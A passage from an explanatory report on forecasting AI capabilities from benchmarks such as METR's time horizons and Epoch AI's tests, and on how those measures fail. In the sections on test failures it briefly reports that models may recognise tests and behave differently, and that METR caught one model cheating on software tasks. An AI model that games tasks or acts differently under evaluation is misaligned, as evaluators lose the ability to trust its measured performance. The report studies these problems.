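| Is it worth its price? | For hard or long tasks; Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found it no better than Claude Opus 5.5 for most purposes |
| Who could use what? | Mollick: the model before launch. The public: the model from 9 November. METR: the related Mythos 5.2, with a text Anthropic could edit |
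| Average, on Humanity's First Exam | 93.4% |
| Best, at least one of sixteen right | 100% |
| Worst, all sixteen right | 73.7%, or 76.9% if refusals and cut-off answers count as right |
| Smaller version | Claude Haiku 5.5: 83.6% on average, 41.6% for all sixteen |
| Set-ups tried | Highest reasoning effort, without tools, on Humanity's First Exam |

The comparison with October assumes that Epoch AI kept its tasks and marking the same. METR called Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks with checkable answers, which supports the same conclusion. METR based this judgement mainly on one task, a version of a contest to train a small model of GPT-2's type as fast as possible, and on what Anthropic told it.

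A reviewer could base forecasts on the 27-hour horizon. In a year, it would reach about 89 hours if it doubled every seven months, the long-term rate METR first reported, or about 272 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. A reviewer who thinks the faster rate is likely to slow might write, "There is an 80% chance that METR will have reported a horizon above 89 hours for a public model by 20 November 2027, and a 35% chance that it will have reported one above 272 hours." A third forecast could give the chance that some model meets Epoch AI's standard on at least one of the November tasks by the same date. These forecasts would be easy to score, and they could be badly wrong in either direction.

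### Where the procedure fails

A test stops being useful once models get nearly everything right. Latent Space's report on the launch of GPT-6 Astra says the model scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, so a successor has almost no room to show that it is better. METR had the same problem with long tasks. In May 2026 it warned that its time horizons, which estimate how long a task a model can complete, were unreliable above 16 hours with the tasks it was using. Of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only 5 and estimated the rest.

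ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that METR's time horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3 if the human task times are off by as much as people typically differ from one another. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so a reviewer can trust the growth rate more than the number of hours. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger people for the harder tasks, which might also change the growth rate.

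New tests are expensive and can have faults. Epoch AI reviewed eight benchmarks in October. It verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge the other four.

Models may also recognise a test. In the simplest case, a question resembles one from the training text. In 8% of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam, the model solved the well-known version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, and overlooked the detail that the researchers had changed. Kelly and colleagues keep 432 of their 544 questions private so that companies cannot train on them. The problem is harder if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently from how it would in ordinary use. Repeating the test doesn't help, because the model may detect it every time.

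Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. METR now searches for cheating with software and by hand before it publishes a time horizon, but reviewers can still miss some. Epoch AI tests models on its own office work, which probably makes the test harder for them to recognise, but experts have to mark every result.

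Companies also keep some of the most useful evidence secret. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw internal data on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic then removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on removed material. That is more than outsiders usually get, but readers have to take the conclusions largely on trust. In 2019, anyone could at least check OpenAI's claim that larger was better against the scores it had published.

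Finally, the rate of progress can change. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been too low. Those three mostly covered programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and companies can train models on the results. The fourth showed no clear change, though it had only about twelve months of earlier data for comparison. A reviewer should not assume that a rate measured on checkable tasks applies to other work.

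Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmark results and performance in actual use is already very large. Naam compared horizons at an 80% success rate, inferred from benchmark scores, with OpenAI's and Google's figures on their own staff's use of AI. The inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figures for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of the gap may come from the method, since Naam estimated the horizons from a general index and some staff requests may be impossible for anyone to fulfil. Even if the true ratio were only five, a company that planned its staffing around the benchmark figures would be in trouble.

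### When only today's performance matters

These problems strengthen the case for ignoring forecasts and judging a product only by what it can do now. A buyer can test present performance, whereas claims about the future often come from people with something to sell. A buyer who waits usually loses little, because the better model will be for sale when it arrives. A company that had used GPT-2 to answer customers' questions in 2019 would have gained nothing from GPT-3 being a year away.

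This is the right approach for choosing a tool, and Epoch AI follows it. Its tests used to include a basic chart-making task. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable chart in one try most of the time, Epoch AI dropped the task and partly automated that step in its own work. It still treated a score of 65% on the other tasks as a failure. Where a mistake could do serious harm, as with medical advice, the buyer should look at the model's worst current results and give the average much less weight.

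The approach works badly for decisions that take years to carry out. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes a test in which people judge whether an AI's work on a freelance project, such as a building design or an animation, is at least as good as a professional's. When the test came out, the best system passed on 2.5% of the projects. Fable 5 later passed on 15.8%, partly because of better software around the model. A client with a project to finish this week can conclude that a person is still the safer choice. But a student deciding whether to train as an animator, or a government planning support for people who lose work, needs to know how fast the figure is rising.

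Safety planning also has to look ahead, as OpenAI tried to do in 2019, and so does a university that needs two years to introduce a new programming course. If METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, it will be about 11 times as long when the first students arrive, and if it doubles every 3.6 months, about 100 times. The university cannot know which rate will hold, but it can be fairly sure that a course designed around what models fail at today will be out of date by then.
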